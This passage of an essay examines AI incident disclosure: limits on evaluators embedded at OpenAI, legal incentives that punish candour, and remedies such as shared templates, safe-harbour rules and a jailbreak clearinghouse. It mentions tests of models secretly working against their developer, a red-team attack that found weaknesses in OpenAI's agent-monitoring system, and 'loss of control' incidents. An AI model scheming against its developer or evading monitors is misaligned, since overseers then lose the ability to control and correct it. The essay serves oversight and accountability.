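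OpenAI's programme has attracted more criticism. Under Apollo's terms, evaluators contacted by an employee who isn't on the approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their "blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

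Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitoring system for two weeks. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs, but if it can't access the logs, OpenAI has to confirm the story first. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing gossip, but it also lets OpenAI influence whether they can publish some of their best leads. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's freedom to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

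Assessors also have limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The new assessments are longer, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes staff working on site. But even six weeks is short for assessing a company whose own review of past incidents covers tens of petabytes of data.

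None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and this is the most serious gap. METR will study misbehaviour in one very large training run, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers understand and correct models during training. thezvi still welcomes all four projects as useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow.

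Payment also affects how far readers can trust an evaluator. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, so losing one company's cooperation would not ruin it. But Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter against such commercial ties. An evaluator that earns more from selling a company's products than from checking them has a good reason to be lenient.

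Evaluators can find problems even with limited access. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A developer could use evaluators in the same way to test its disclosure decisions. For example, it could let them choose 50 cases at random from those it had decided not to publish, read the full records, and report how many they would have published. That number would show readers how selective the company had been, without naming a user or revealing a method.

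### Whether candour is punished

All these pressures can backfire. The developer that searches hardest for problems finds the most, and if it publishes them, it will look like the most dangerous company in the industry. Its opponents may use these disclosures against it in court or in Congress, while a rival that never searched its logs has no findings to disclose.

Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and that it would lose $50 million if somebody else exposed the incident first. If the company cares only about money, it will stay silent whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%. This threshold is the cost of admission divided by the cost of exposure.

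There is some evidence that admissions harm the companies that make them. The blog astral100, whose author identifies itself as an AI agent based on Claude, describes a lawsuit over the US government's decision to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A brief supporting the government quoted Anthropic's published statements about its models, along with Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI would destroy humanity, as evidence that the company was dangerous. If this account is accurate, the brief used Anthropic's openness against it. But it was the only brief supporting the government, compared with 15 supporting Anthropic, and the government had already made its decision, so the statements may have done little damage.

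Barton-Cooper and Gleave identify a similar problem with reports from outsiders. They quote legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody acknowledge an alarming email. This could explain why SpaceXAI never properly answered Barton-Cooper, though an overworked safety team would explain it equally well.

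California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If OpenAI's own review uncovered many of the 80, other companies' lawyers will notice that a thorough search gave the state its evidence.

Silence has also harmed companies, though. OpenAI had to apologise for it after both the Medicare breach and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A company will underestimate the risk of exposure if it considers only the bad press it got the last time it admitted a problem and the lack of coverage the last time it stayed silent. The objection is therefore a good reason to make honest disclosure less damaging and exposure more likely, but it gives little reason to expect less disclosure.

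### Making candour cheaper

A common template would make it harder for a company to look safe by searching less. Every developer would report, on the same date, how many incidents it found, how many of these affected outsiders, how long it took to warn those outsiders, and how much of its data it searched. Incident counts can mislead without the last figure. Suppose one company searches all its test runs and reports 40 incidents, while another searches a tenth of its runs and reports eight. The second reports a fifth as many incidents, but if its other runs are similar, it has about 80, twice as many as the first.

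Careful wording can also make candour less damaging to a company, but only up to a point. astral100 suggests that companies ask how a hostile lawyer would read a draft. This is sensible, but one of its examples is flawed. It proposes replacing the statement that a model put its chance of being conscious at 15 to 20% with a statement that 15 to 20% of test runs produced signs of awareness. These are different claims, and a company that swapped one for the other would be misreporting its results to avoid embarrassment.

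Legal protection for good-faith reports would help more. American aviation has used it since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and promptly reports it to a system run by NASA will usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a company that reported an incident quickly and completely, and prevent its opponents from using the report itself to prove negligence. Victims should still be able to sue using the underlying logs, so that a company can't escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it first.

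Companies could also disclose incidents together. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI attracted most of the attention because the attack on Hugging Face became public before the similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. If all four had searched their logs and published on the same day, readers would have seen that the problem was industry-wide and could have compared the companies fairly. But the slowest company could delay the rest, so a joint announcement needs a fixed deadline, when the companies that are ready publish and name any that aren't. Companies should never delay private warnings to victims to fit the joint schedule.

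Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a shared standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After giving developers a limited time to fix the problem, it would help the researcher publish. It would also release figures for each model, including how long its developer took to fix problems, so a company that responded slowly would stand out more than one that had received many reports.

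The idea is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Once the center has a report, no single software maker can suppress the flaw indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process. Developers don't have to respond to those reports, so the tool will work best if large customers start asking developers why they haven't responded.
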